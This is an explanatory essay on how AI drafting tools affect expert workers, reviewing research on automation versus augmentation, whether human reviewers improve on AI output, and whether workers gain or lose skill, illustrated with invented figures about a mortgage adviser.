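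Their example comes from flying. In 2009 the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 froze and the autopilot switched off, leaving the crew to fly the plane. The pilots had little recent practice at flying by hand and faced at least nineteen warning and caution messages. They stalled a plane that could still fly, and it crashed. A head-up display, by contrast, projects the plane's speed, direction and pitch into the pilot's line of sight and leaves the flying to the pilot. If it fails during a landing, the pilot's hands are already on the controls. Airlines have found that planes suffer fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with these displays than when the plane lands itself.

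A tool that produces a finished letter for the adviser works more like the autopilot. The adviser's knowledge matters only when the draft is wrong. A drafting tool modelled on the head-up display might show the mortgage contract's repayment clause beside the paragraph the adviser was writing. It would save less time, but the adviser would think about the charge while writing the letter.

Autor and Manyika, who is a Google executive, recommend collaboration where full automation isn't yet possible, but they don't consider it better in itself. Their example is a lift, which nobody wants to collaborate with. In August 2025 they expected full automation to remain impossible for most expert work for most of the next decade. Microsoft and others have since started selling agents that return finished work, so firms are already attempting more automation than Autor and Manyika recommended.

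Autor and Manyika think that a tool can't both automate and collaborate in the same task at the same time, and that its role depends on both its design and its user. They report that experts tend to use chatbots to test and develop ideas, while novices often treat them as oracles. The same chatbot would then be a collaboration tool for a senior adviser and an automation tool for a trainee, which would make it hard to classify tools before they go on sale.

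### One worker's automation is another's augmentation

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue in *The Turing Transformation*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Acemoglu, that a tool's effects depend on whose tasks it automates, and that automating a rare skill can help most workers.

In this version of their two-task job, the first task takes a rare skill and anybody can do the second. Firms hire only people with the rare skill, who do both tasks, and everyone else works elsewhere for less. Then a machine takes over the first task, and anybody can do the job.

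Suppose, with invented figures that fit the model, that one worker in three has the rare skill and earns 100 a day, while the other two earn 60 elsewhere. With the machine, each can produce 90 a day after paying for it. If firms compete for workers, all three earn 90. The skilled worker loses 10, the others gain 30 each, and total pay rises from 220 to 270. *The Turing Transformation* takes its title from this kind of outcome, in which a machine copies a human skill, as Brynjolfsson feared, and most workers are better off. But if all three workers had the skill at the start, each one's pay would fall from 100 to 90, so the same model produces the Turing Trap when the automated skill is common.

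The result also depends on who keeps the gains. If the machine's owner raised its price until workers kept only 60 a day, unskilled workers would gain nothing and skilled workers would lose 40. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb accept that AI firms might have enough market power to do this, and they present their argument as plausible, not proven.

One of their examples is an AI drafting tool that a mentor set up for a British landscaper with poor literacy. It turned his notes into polite, correctly punctuated emails to customers. The tool automates work that writers do for a living, but for the landscaper it removes a barrier between him and the people who would pay for his gardening.

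The opposing side has an almost identical example. Food-delivery workers in China have to phone customers to get into buildings, which put workers with hearing impairments at a disadvantage. In 2024 a delivery platform added a chatbot that turned these workers' text into speech and the customers' speech into text. Their customer reviews caught up with those of other workers, and they went on to outperform those workers. Acemoglu and colleagues call this pro-worker AI. Like the landscaper's email tool, the chatbot takes over something most people can do for themselves, in this case talking on the phone, and so lets the worker's real skill count.

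*The Turing Transformation* also makes the argument in reverse. Computers and the internet did things that people couldn't do, so they ought to count as augmentation, but they mostly raised the pay of well-educated workers and displaced people in the middle. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, reach a similar result with a theoretical model in which AI automates nothing. Improving the AI can still raise or lower inequality, depending on how workers spread themselves across tasks.

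### Whether "pro-worker" can be defined

Joshua Gans responded to *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* within weeks in a post on his newsletter, arguing that the paper's definition contradicts itself. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, and a technology that expands what workers can do tends to make it less scarce. This matters most for expertise-levelling technology, and Gans points out that education also levels expertise. When few people could read and write, those who could did very well. Universal schooling ended their advantage, yet nobody calls it bad for workers.

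Gans also objects that the nine policies don't follow from any particular market failure. Economists justified taxing fossil fuels by showing that their price left out the cost of pollution, and he asks what the price of AI leaves out. This criticism is too broad, since a tax system that favours equipment over workers is a specific distortion, which the tax proposal would correct. The criticism applies better to some of the other policies, such as loosening licensing rules, which would mainly spread expertise-levelling tools that Acemoglu and colleagues themselves call a mixed blessing.

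Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, objects more generally that the effect on workers depends on the economy, not the technology. As with the firm that needed six more clients to keep its third adviser, a tool that speeds up letters can create jobs or remove them, depending on how much more clients buy. No one could predict which will happen from the tool's design.

Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipate this, since they call the augmenting kinds ambiguous because of falling prices. They could also reply that demand can't preserve the value of expertise that a machine has fully taken over, because clients won't pay for letter-writing skill that the work no longer needs, however many letters they order. That is true of a particular skill, but workers have others. An adviser whose letters a machine now writes can spend more time on the advice itself, as Gans and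 Goldfarb argue.

### When a junior can write the senior's letter

Suppose a new tool lets a junior adviser write a letter that only a senior could write before, explaining what a client should do about an inheritance that involves a trust and a second marriage. Acemoglu and colleagues would call the tool expertise-levelling, and Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb would say that it automates the senior's task and augments the junior. They would agree about who gains and loses. The junior can do better-paid work, the senior loses some scarcity value unless there are harder cases to move on to, and clients pay less.

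Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, treat this case as a separate force called simplification, in which technology lowers the skill that a task requires. They estimated a model of the US labour market from workers' careers and used AI models to rate how far AI could simplify, augment or automate each task. In their scenario of moderate AI progress, the ratio of high earners' wages (at the 90th percentile) to low earners' wages (at the 10th) falls by 24%, mostly because of simplification, and average wages rise by 28%, mostly because of automation and augmentation. When they include the cost of adopting AI, which is highest for less skilled workers, the ratio still falls by 15% but average wages rise by only 0.3%. The estimates depend on the AI ratings and on many assumptions, but they favour Gans's view that levelling can be good for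 most workers.

They also find a loss that Gans's comparison with schooling leaves out. In the model, people gain skills by doing tasks that are slightly too hard for them, so when AI makes tasks easier, people learn less and average skill falls. Verbal skills lose the most value. Schooling gives pupils an ability they can use anywhere, whereas a tool may leave the ability in the software, which is why Autor has remarked that AI equalises performance but not skill.

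Two tools could both let the junior produce the senior's letter. One reads the file, writes the letter and asks for a signature. The other asks the junior how the trust affects the second spouse, shows how a senior handled a similar case, points out a clause the junior has missed, and leaves the junior to decide and write. The letters might be equally good, and both tools would count as expertise-levelling. But anybody could sign the first tool's letter, so competition would soon push the junior's pay towards an untrained clerk's. The second tool would still need a user who understands trusts. Acemoglu and colleagues draw the same contrast between two imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics, one so directive that "any kid with a screwdriver" could follow it and one that advises a trained technician.

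The objection therefore shows that a tool's design does not determine whether workers as a group gain. Their gain depends on how many people have the skill, how much more customers buy and who keeps the savings. Autor and Thompson's work, as Gans describes it in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, shows that wages and employment can move in opposite directions. If software takes over the routine part of an occupation, the remaining work demands more expertise, so pay can rise while fewer people qualify. If it takes over the expert part, more people can do the job, but for lower pay.

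The objection leaves a narrower distinction, which is whether, for one task and one user, the quality of the result still depends on what that person knows. A firm could test this by giving the tool to a senior adviser and a complete beginner. If the senior adviser's letters are still better, the tool relies on the user's judgement. If they are no better, the tool has probably replaced that judgement, even if the product's name suggests otherwise. Equally good letters could also mean that the tool had taught the beginner something, and the firm would have to take the tool away to find out. The answer can change as the tool improves or as its users stop reading the drafts.

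## Does a person reviewing AI output do better than the person or the AI alone?

Economists who expect judgement to gain value assume that people can improve a competent draft, and that people with better judgement will improve it more. Critics who expect AI to take over judgement think that reviewers will soon add nothing. Testing these predictions requires scores on the same tasks for people alone, the AI alone and people working with the AI. Without a score for the AI alone, an experiment can show that the AI helps people, but not whether people improve on its work.

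### People with and without the tool

In Noy and Zhang's 2023 experiment, professionals using ChatGPT finished their writing in 37% less time and earned higher grades than those without it. But many submitted its first output unedited, so they may have added little beyond their instructions.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports both gains and losses from using AI in a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The AI was GPT-4, then the most capable model available. Each consultant first did one task unaided. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Good results could count towards a consultant's bonus.

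About half of the consultants worked through 18 tasks for launching a new shoe, such as proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks and worked 25.1% faster. Human graders scored their answers 5.7 out of 10 on average, or 5.9 for those who also had the introduction, compared with 4.4 for consultants without AI. Consultants who had done badly on the first task gained the most, but the better ones gained too.

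The other half had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with people inside the company. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers had tested and adjusted the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if somebody simply pasted in the instructions and files. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% with GPT-4 and 60% with GPT-4 and the introduction. On average, using AI lowered the share who were right by 19 percentage points, which the abstract gives as "19%", but the drop is about 23% of the 84.5% rate without AI.

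GPT-4 also made the consultants' mistakes harder to spot. Graders who didn't know which brand was right gave recommendations written with AI higher marks for coherence, even among the wrong answers. The consultants with AI spent 18% to 30% less time on the case.

A single task that the researchers designed for GPT-4 to fail can't show how often AI misleads people, and a current model might well solve it. The result still matters because the participants were professionals doing familiar work, most of them would have found the answer unaided, and they were free to ignore GPT-4's answer. With GPT-4, they did better than GPT-4 alone but worse than people working without it, as in Zanardelli's simulation when combining a person and a machine only averaged their scores.

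### Measured against the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Combinations fell short mainly when the task was to make a decision, such as classifying an image, and did better when it was to create content. They also tended to beat both the person and the AI when people were better than the AI at the task, and to fall short when the AI was better.

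A person reviewing AI output can do better than one of the two would alone but worse than the other. Suppose an adviser and a drafting tool each make recommendations for the same 100 clients.

| Number of clients | Adviser's recommendation | Tool's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | Right | Right |
| 16 | Wrong | Right |
| 6 | Right | Wrong |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong |

The adviser is right 80 times and the tool 90 times. If the adviser reviews the tool's recommendations, the review can affect the result only in the 22 cases where exactly one of them is right. An adviser who chose by tossing a coin would be right in 11 of those cases, for a total of 85, halfway between the two. To beat the tool, the adviser has to choose correctly in more than 16 of the 22, or about 73%. An adviser who always chose correctly would be right 96 times.

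The average result in the meta-analysis is therefore what we would expect if reviewers can often tell a good answer from a bad one, but not often enough. People who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at choosing between two answers, which may be why they gain from working with it.

An adviser's letter to a client involves both creating content and making a decision. According to MIT Sloan, creating content with generative AI is among the tasks where combinations of people and AI are most likely to succeed. The adviser can keep the tool's opening and rewrite its ending, for example. But when the letter recommends whether the client should pay off the mortgage, the adviser mostly has to take one answer or the other. Reviewing the draft may therefore improve the prose and still make the recommendation worse.

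The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so most predate current models, and many used simple systems that sorted cases into categories. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also points out that the results varied enormously. Nearly 98% of the variation came from real differences between the experiments rather than chance. The average is therefore a poor guide to any one case, though the patterns by type of task and by the relative skill of the person and the AI are more useful.

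### Knowing when to defer

The economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues ran an experiment with professional radiologists to study why people choose badly (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Seeing an AI system's predictions didn't consistently improve the radiologists' diagnoses, but seeing more information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the two as separate evidence although both came largely from the same image.

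Suppose a radiologist and an AI, both starting from even odds, each put the chance of a disease at 80%. If their evidence were independent, the combined chance would be about 94% (odds of 16 to 1). If both were reacting to the same shadow on the image, it would still be about 80%. A radiologist who overlooks this shared evidence becomes too confident whenever the AI agrees. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to send each case to either a radiologist or the AI than to have a radiologist use the AI.

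The radiologists relied on the AI too little and the consultants relied on it too much, so advice to trust AI more, or to trust it less, won't help everyone. People's confidence may also affect how carefully they check its work. Lee and colleagues' 2025 survey of knowledge workers linked confidence in the AI to less critical thinking. Riva and colleagues note that people in the survey who were more confident in themselves reported more critical thinking. But neither kind of confidence guarantees that a person is right. A self-confident adviser might check every draft and still override good recommendations.

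People may need practice to learn when an AI system is reliable, and most experiments gave them none. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the experiments in the meta-analysis. In a typical one, participants judged about 30 cases in a single session and were not told which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions that gave participants this feedback.

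When people got feedback, the person and AI together scored 0.12 SD above the better of the two alone, compared with 0.17 SD below when they got none. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers. Together they then scored 0.30 SD above the better of the two with feedback and 0.31 SD below without it. People who never find out whether the AI was right may find a wrong answer more convincing when it comes with an explanation.

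This evidence is tentative. Only the loss from explanations without feedback is clearly different from zero, and none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so something else about those studies might explain the pattern. Berger and colleagues also cite Hullman and colleagues, who argue that some of the experiments gave participants too little information for even an ideal decision-maker to find the right answer, in which case a poor result is not evidence of poor judgement.

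If reviewers need feedback, though, many of them are badly placed to learn. Berger and colleagues note that delayed or noisy feedback makes learning harder. A client who should have kept their savings may not realise it for years, and may never tell the adviser. A programmer can run the code and see whether it works, and so has a much better chance of learning when to trust the tool.

### What a skilled reviewer adds to an agent

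*CollabSkill* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of people working with AI agents. The researchers used the freelancing website Upwork to recruit 93 US workers with an average of nearly ten years' experience in their occupations. Each worker did tasks from their own field, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck, with a randomly assigned AI agent. The workers completed 386 sessions with five agents. The researchers also ran agents alone on the same tasks, using instructions that AI researchers had written.

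The results depended heavily on the worker's skill. The quarter of workers whom Shao and colleagues rated most skilled, working with the agent, beat the agent alone in 74% of comparisons. The least skilled quarter beat it in only 27%, so in most cases the agent would have done better without them.

To rate the workers, Shao and colleagues treated the score of each session as a sum:

score = agent's skill + worker's skill + chance.

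If a worker does well with several agents, the model attributes the success to the worker. Riva and colleagues point out that the ratings come from the same sessions as the comparisons, so workers who happened to do well would both count as skilled and win more often. The effect could be large because each worker did only about four tasks. If every worker had an even chance of beating the agent on each of four tasks, the quarter with the most wins would win about 81% of the time by luck alone, and the quarter with the fewest about 19%. Shao and colleagues ranked workers by estimated skill instead of wins, which should weaken the effect. Even so, some of the gap between 74% and 27% is probably luck.

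Other results suggest that workers' skill does have some effect. Workers who said before the study that they were familiar with AI chatbots tended to have higher ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.30. Sessions also scored higher when workers used AI more skilfully, for example by clarifying the goal, while the number of messages they sent made no difference. Skill at working with an agent isn't necessarily the same as judgement about mortgages or contracts, though. AI systems also did the grading. Their scores agreed fairly well with the official ones in a check on 135 pieces of work, with a correlation of 0.72, but they may still miss errors that an expert would notice.

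After the study, workers in the lower half by skill trusted agents more than before, by about one point on a seven-point scale, while trust among the more skilled half hardly changed. This looks like the start of overreliance, and Riva and colleagues raise the possibility that trust grows fastest among people who judge AI least accurately. But a worker whose changes usually make the agent's work worse would be right to trust it more. Their employer would do better to give them a different role or teach them what the best workers do.

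Experiments also differ on whether stronger or weaker workers gain from AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite one on law exams, in which AI helped the weakest students greatly while the strongest did worse. In another, AI advice helped successful small-business owners in Kenya, while struggling owners did worse when they followed it. The results may differ because the tasks do. An exam answer mostly needs writing, which AI can do for anybody, but business advice helps only owners who can tell which parts suit their business, and that takes payoff judgement.

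A firm can't choose a tool for its reviewers from solo scores alone, because the model that does best alone isn't necessarily the best one to work with. In Shao and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's Codex scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Claude Code when each worked alone, at 78.0 against 77.2 out of 100, but Claude Code did better when they worked with people. Claude Cowork, which runs the same model as Claude Code in a graphical interface for people who aren't programmers, did better still. *RealCLI* (2026) tested 33 combinations of models and settings on the same tasks and also found that models with about the same success rate differed in how well they collaborated.

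Reviewers leave most of what agents produce unchanged. *Kolab* (2026) recorded professionals working with agents on long tasks, and found that the share of output they adopted unchanged ranged from 57% in legal work to 79% in the sciences and in computing. Lawyers modified 41% of the output, about twice the rate in any other field. Leaving a good draft alone is the right choice, so these figures can't show whether lawyers review more carefully or simply prefer to rewrite.

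More reviewers don't necessarily help. Kotalwar, Das and Rosé simulated teams of people and AI agents in 1,482 sessions (*Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026). Adding members could lower performance when nobody had organised who did what. Performance improved, most clearly in teams of three, when the team shared a memory and one designated member had to approve certain actions. However, AI played the people, and Shao and colleagues warn that simulated users tend to be far more cooperative than real ones.

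### When the AI is better than most experts

In the meta-analysis, people helped most when they were better than the AI, and in some professional tasks they no longer are. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Stone, Salinas and colleagues had 16 US law professors write and answer 40 questions of the kind students ask about contract law. The professors then compared 2,918 pairs of answers without knowing whether a professor or AI had written each one. They preferred the AI's answer to another professor's in about 75% of comparisons. They flagged 3.5% of the AI's answers as harmful to students, and 12% of the professors'. The AI did about as well as the best professor in the group.

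According to ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds*, the AI's answers came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, which newer models have since overtaken. The researchers matched these answers to the professors' in length and structure, so the professors weren't simply rewarding longer ones. Julian Nyarko, who led the study, told Stanford Law School that the team chose law because it requires judgement as well as factual knowledge.

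The study didn't include professors who edited the AI's answers, so it can't show whether review would have helped. Reviewing an answer takes a different ability from writing one, so professors might be useful reviewers even though most of them wrote worse answers than the AI. They largely agreed with each other about which answers were better, so they could recognise quality that they hadn't produced themselves. They preferred the professor's answer in about a quarter of comparisons, which suggests that a reviewer who saw both answers could sometimes improve on the AI. Nyarko also cautioned that good answers don't settle how to use AI so that students learn.

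As a tool improves, fewer people can usefully review its work, and even the best reviewers add less. Suppose the tool in the invented example improves until it is right for 96 of the 100 clients, while the adviser is still right for 80. Both are right for 78 clients, only the tool for 18, only the adviser for 2, and neither for 2. To beat the tool, the adviser now has to choose correctly in more than 18 of the 20 cases where only one of them is right, or 90%, compared with 73% before. A perfect reviewer would add only two right answers instead of six.

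An adviser who has information the tool lacks can still improve on its advice. If the client mentioned a second marriage on the phone, the adviser can see that the tool's advice about the will is wrong without having to reason better than the tool. The radiologists also did better with more information about the patient. A firm could give the tool the same information, for example by recording the phone call. The adviser would then have to contribute something else, such as asking the question that led the client to mention the marriage.

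People may not keep their advantage in creating content either. *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (2026) compares pairs of AI agents with pairs of people on three creative tasks. The people were volunteers from a UK university's pool who worked together by online chat. They weren't creative professionals and had no AI help, so the study is weak evidence about what a skilled writer could add to an AI draft.

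### An experiment that would settle the question

The adviser's firm could test this on its own letters. It would take a random sample of past cases whose outcomes it knows, so that cases aren't picked because AI does well or badly on them. For each case, it would get a letter from an adviser working alone, a letter from a current model working alone, and a version of the model's letter that an adviser had reviewed. It would also have a second AI system review the model's letter. If that improved the letter as much as the adviser's review did, the firm wouldn't need a person to review it.

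The firm should keep each draft as it was before review and compare it with the reviewed version. This would show how many errors the reviewer removed and how many they introduced, which can't be worked out from an overall score. The graders would need to know the outcome of each case but not who wrote the letter, because graders in the consultants' experiment found wrong answers more coherent when AI had helped to write them. The firm would also have to measure each adviser's skill on separate cases beforehand, to avoid the circularity in the ratings of the Upwork workers.

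Two further variations would test explanations for poor results. The firm could tell a random half of the advisers the outcome after each case, to see whether feedback helps people learn when to defer. It could also vary how long advisers spend on each letter. *Completion ≠ Collaboration* proposes measuring how much more useful an agent becomes as its user puts in more effort, and the same measure would show when extra reading is no longer worth the adviser's time.

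The firm would need a larger experiment if the model were better. If, as in the earlier invented figures, 10% of drafts contain a serious error and careful review reduces this to 3%, the firm would need about 190 letters in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only 1% of drafts contained a serious error and review reduced this to 0.3%, it would need about 2,060. Comparing each draft with its own reviewed version would reduce both numbers, but a small firm might still be unable to tell whether its reviewers were helping.

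Repeating the experiment with each new model would distinguish the competing views. If judgement is becoming more valuable, reviewed letters should stay better than unreviewed ones, and the advisers with the best judgement should keep their lead. If AI is taking over judgement, the difference between reviewed and unreviewed letters should shrink towards zero for everyone. The difference might instead shrink for most advisers but not the best few, in which case judgement would matter more in their jobs and less in everyone else's.

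## What workers can do without the tool after using it

Years of using a drafting tool could make an adviser better or worse at the work. The adviser's letters from those years can't show which, because the tool contributed to all of them. Finding out requires testing the adviser without it.

### Better drafts, then a test without the tool

Patent law is a good field for this kind of test because small differences in wording matter and specialists can grade them. A patent application describes an invention and contains claims, the sentences that define what the patent protects. Lawyers need years of supervised practice to write claims that hold up in court.

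*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms for three months. A random two-thirds of the lawyers received InFlow, a writing tool that Google Labs was developing, while the rest used their usual legal software until the trial ended. According to a Korean summary of the trial, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026), InFlow could rewrite a selected passage on request and insert text at a chosen point. It could also check work, by commenting on a draft as an editor, an expert or a reader might, or by searching a document for inconsistencies under rules that the user set.

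After roughly 10 days, and again after roughly 90, each lawyer drafted part of a patent application from an inventor's notes and drawings for a made-up invention. Six attorneys from another firm graded the drafts, two to each draft, without knowing who had used AI. They judged whether the claims were enforceable, whether they were broad and flexible enough to be valuable, and how accurate, complete and clear the text was. Drafts by lawyers with InFlow were better by 0.34 standard deviations the first time and 0.38 the second. The smaller gain is equivalent to moving up about 10 percentile points within the control group. Lawyers with less than seven years' experience gained more than their seniors.

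In the last task, the lawyers could not use AI. Each had to correct the errors of substance and style in a flawed patent draft and list the draft's strengths and weaknesses. Patent lawyers regularly review one another's work this way. One thing they look for is "patent profanity", words such as "must" and "essential" that can unnecessarily narrow a patent's scope.

Lawyers with at least seven years' experience who had worked with InFlow scored 0.45 SD higher on this review than equally senior lawyers who hadn't, enough to move an average senior to about the 67th percentile. Junior lawyers who had worked with InFlow did no better on average than other juniors. More of them scored well and more scored badly, according to *Does better work always mean better workers?*, a Google Research paper by Autor and Tanya Rodchenko.

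The lawyers whose drafts improved most showed no average gain in skill, but a partner who saw only the drafts would have concluded that the juniors had benefited most. Autor told Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ tackles Gen Z’s AI paradox*, that AI is "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer", because only people who already had "foundational mental models" improved their skills. He also warned young professionals about "the illusion of competence". A partner gives a junior the same praise for a good draft whether or not the junior could have written it without AI.

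### How far to trust the patent result

By the final task, about a third of each group had dropped out, leaving 62 lawyers who had used InFlow and 29 who hadn't. The similar dropout rates are reassuring, but the lawyers who stayed may still have differed between the groups. For example, lawyers who used InFlow and disliked it may have been more likely to drop out.

Only 24 of the 91 who finished were juniors, 17 who had used InFlow and 7 who had not. If scores have the same standard deviation (SD) in both groups, the difference between the groups' averages has a standard error of roughly 0.45 SD. An observed gain of zero is therefore compatible with a true gain or loss of up to about 0.9 SD. The juniors could have learned as much as the seniors did without the trial detecting it, and two or three unusual scores could account for much of the wider spread.

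The seniors' result is firmer but still imprecise. With 45 seniors who had used InFlow and 22 who hadn't, the same calculation gives a standard error of about 0.26 SD, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from zero to almost 1 SD. Accounting for differences between firms can narrow this range. The graders' scores also agreed only moderately, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.59, which makes real differences harder to detect.

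The review task may have favoured seniors too. Autor and colleagues chose it because it resembles the judgement that senior lawyers exercise without AI, so the seniors had done more of this work before the trial and probably did more during it. An AI system wrote the flawed draft, and three months of reading AI text may have taught InFlow's users what sort of mistake to expect. That is useful in a firm that drafts with AI, but it is a narrower gain than better judgement about patents.

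The lawyers did not draft an application without the tool at the end of the trial, so it can't show whether their implementation skill declined while their reviewing improved. They also took no unaided test at the start, although the plan that Autor registered in advance, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (2025), included one. The plan described review tasks in both rounds and up to 350 participants. Random assignment still makes the comparison between the groups fair, but without a starting score, a gap between them could mean that InFlow's users improved, that the others lost skill, or both.

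Google built the tool, ran and funded the study, and employs all six of Autor's co-authors. The 11 firms in the trial also draft patents for Google. The registered plan lists Google's "product user acquisition goals" as one reason for making the group with the tool twice the size of the other. However, the researchers registered their grading criteria in advance, outside lawyers did the grading blind, and the result for juniors does not make the tool look good.

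The review skill that the seniors improved will matter more if lawyers stop writing first drafts. According to Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*, current and former in-house lawyers from Google and Meta told a conference that experienced attorneys in blind tests often prefer AI-drafted patents to human ones. Both companies develop AI, so they have an interest in this claim. If the claim is true, lawyers lose little at work by being unable to draft unaided, but they have nothing to add unless they can find the flaws in a good draft.

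### Gains that stayed and gains that went

The best evidence that workers with little experience can learn from an AI assistant comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support agents working for a software company that introduced an assistant in stages. During customer chats, the assistant suggested replies that agents could send, change or ignore. With it, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained the most, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell slightly.

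Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond used unplanned outages of the assistant to measure how agents performed without it, and found that they kept some of the gain. Suppose an agent resolved 20 issues a day before the assistant arrived and 23 with it. During an outage, this agent would resolve 21 or 22. A return to 20 would have suggested that the assistant had simply done part of the work, and a drop below 20 that it had worn away the agent's skill. The assistant had learned from past conversations, including those of the company's best agents, so people who followed its suggestions saw every day what a better colleague would have said.

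An outage is a weaker test than the patent lawyers' review task, however. It is short, and an agent who has spent weeks reading the assistant's suggestions can repeat a useful phrase from memory without understanding the software any better. Agents could have kept part of their gain for a day and lost it over a month. The outages do show that agents had not become helpless without the assistant and remembered some of what they had picked up from it.

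Consultants who used ChatGPT for work outside their field kept no new skills that researchers could detect. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues ran a trial at Boston Consulting Group, reported in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*. Most of the consultants said they had no coding experience. Half received a 20-minute training in ChatGPT, and the others were trained in Stack Overflow and similar public resources. The researchers then assigned each consultant two of three 90-minute data science tasks, which covered coding, statistics and prediction. They had designed the tasks so that ChatGPT could explain them well but not solve them alone.

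The consultants with ChatGPT outscored those without it by 49 percentage points on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction. Those with ChatGPT who already knew a little coding did as well as the firm's data scientists, who worked without AI, on coding and statistics, but far worse on prediction. Everyone then answered technical questions on similar subjects without ChatGPT, and Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that the people who had used it did better. They compare the tool to an exoskeleton, which helps someone lift a weight but doesn't make them stronger once they take it off.

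Consultants who had used ChatGPT were also worse than those who hadn't at guessing which problems it could solve, because they had become overconfident in it. This may matter more for the review step than their lack of statistical knowledge, since a consultant who knows no statistics can still ask a data scientist to check the result, but won't if they think ChatGPT can handle the problem.

The trial is weak evidence about deskilling because the participants had few data science skills to lose. Three hours is also a short time to learn statistics by any method. The researchers recruited 986 consultants and received work from 487, though the abstract gives the sample as 573. The trial does show that capable people whose employer has trained them to use the tool can produce work close to a specialist's without measurably improving their own skills in that specialty.

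### Losing a skill one already had

The only field study that reports a decline among experienced workers comes from medicine, and critics dispute it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies, camera examinations of the bowel, at clinics in Poland that had introduced an AI system to point out possible growths on the screen. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, they compared examinations that the same experienced doctors carried out without AI before and after the system became routine. The adenoma detection rate, a standard measure of how well doctors look, is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

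If the decline is real, the doctors had become worse at a task they had done well for years, and patients would have gone home with growths that the same doctors would once have found. But the study was observational, and the patients examined without AI after the clinics introduced it differed from the earlier ones in ways that affect how many growths there are to find. Suppose, for illustration, that doctors find a growth in 40% of older patients and 17% of younger ones. A clinic that examines equal numbers of each has a detection rate of 28.5%. If older patients make up only a quarter of the examinations done without AI after the system arrives, the rate in those examinations drops to about 23%, although no doctor has become worse. Nobody has shown that the Polish clinics' patients changed this much, but a simple before-and-after comparison can't rule it out.

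Critics also objected that the study covered only 19 doctors and did not report how long each spent looking while withdrawing the camera, which strongly affects what a doctor finds. Two related measures, adenomas per examination and detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, although a general loss of skill should have lowered them too. Critics also cited a 2023 randomised trial by Ladabaum and colleagues, which found that AI systems of this type did not raise detection. That last objection is weaker than it looks, because a doctor could relax while a system monitors the screen, whether or not it improves detection.

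The Polish system also did much less of the work than a generative tool that writes an adviser's letter. It marked a spot on a video and left the doctor to decide what the spot was. One could argue that drafting tools must do more damage because they take over more, or that the comparison fails because spotting a shape on a screen has little in common with writing a recommendation. The airline pilots who lost diagnostic skill to cockpit automation are a closer parallel. For experienced programmers, who use generative tools more than almost anyone, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* found only industry usage data and programmers' own reports.

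### How a worker finds out whether a suggestion was good

Suppose a drafting tool writes that a client may repay up to 10% of the mortgage each year without a charge. An adviser with fifteen years' experience remembers that lenders set different limits, checks the contract, and finds that this lender allows 5%. The adviser corrects the letter and learns something about the lender. A trainee who doesn't know that limits vary leaves the sentence in, and the letter that goes out looks as good as a correct one. The trainee learns that limits vary only if the client complains about a charge.

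In this example, a worker learns from a suggestion by finding out whether it was right, which they can do from prior knowledge or from the outcome. The studies mostly fit this explanation.

| Workers | Experience of the task | How soon a mistake shows | Result without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior patent lawyers | Seven years or more | Often years later | Ahead by about 0.45 SD |
| Junior patent lawyers | Less than seven years | Often years later | No average gain, wider spread |
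| Support agents | From very little to a lot | Often within the conversation | Kept some of the gain |
| Consultants doing data science | Mostly none | Mainly when code fails to run | No detectable gain |
| Colonoscopy doctors | Experienced | Seldom, since a missed growth stays hidden | Detection fell, but critics dispute why |

Workers who had experience, quick feedback or both tended to keep some benefit when they worked without the tool. Senior patent lawyers gained without quick feedback, and they could judge a suggested claim against hundreds they had already written. Inexperienced support agents also learned, and they could see whether the customer's problem went away. Experience alone doesn't explain the results, because inexperienced consultants apparently didn't learn as the support agents did, and experienced doctors may have declined.

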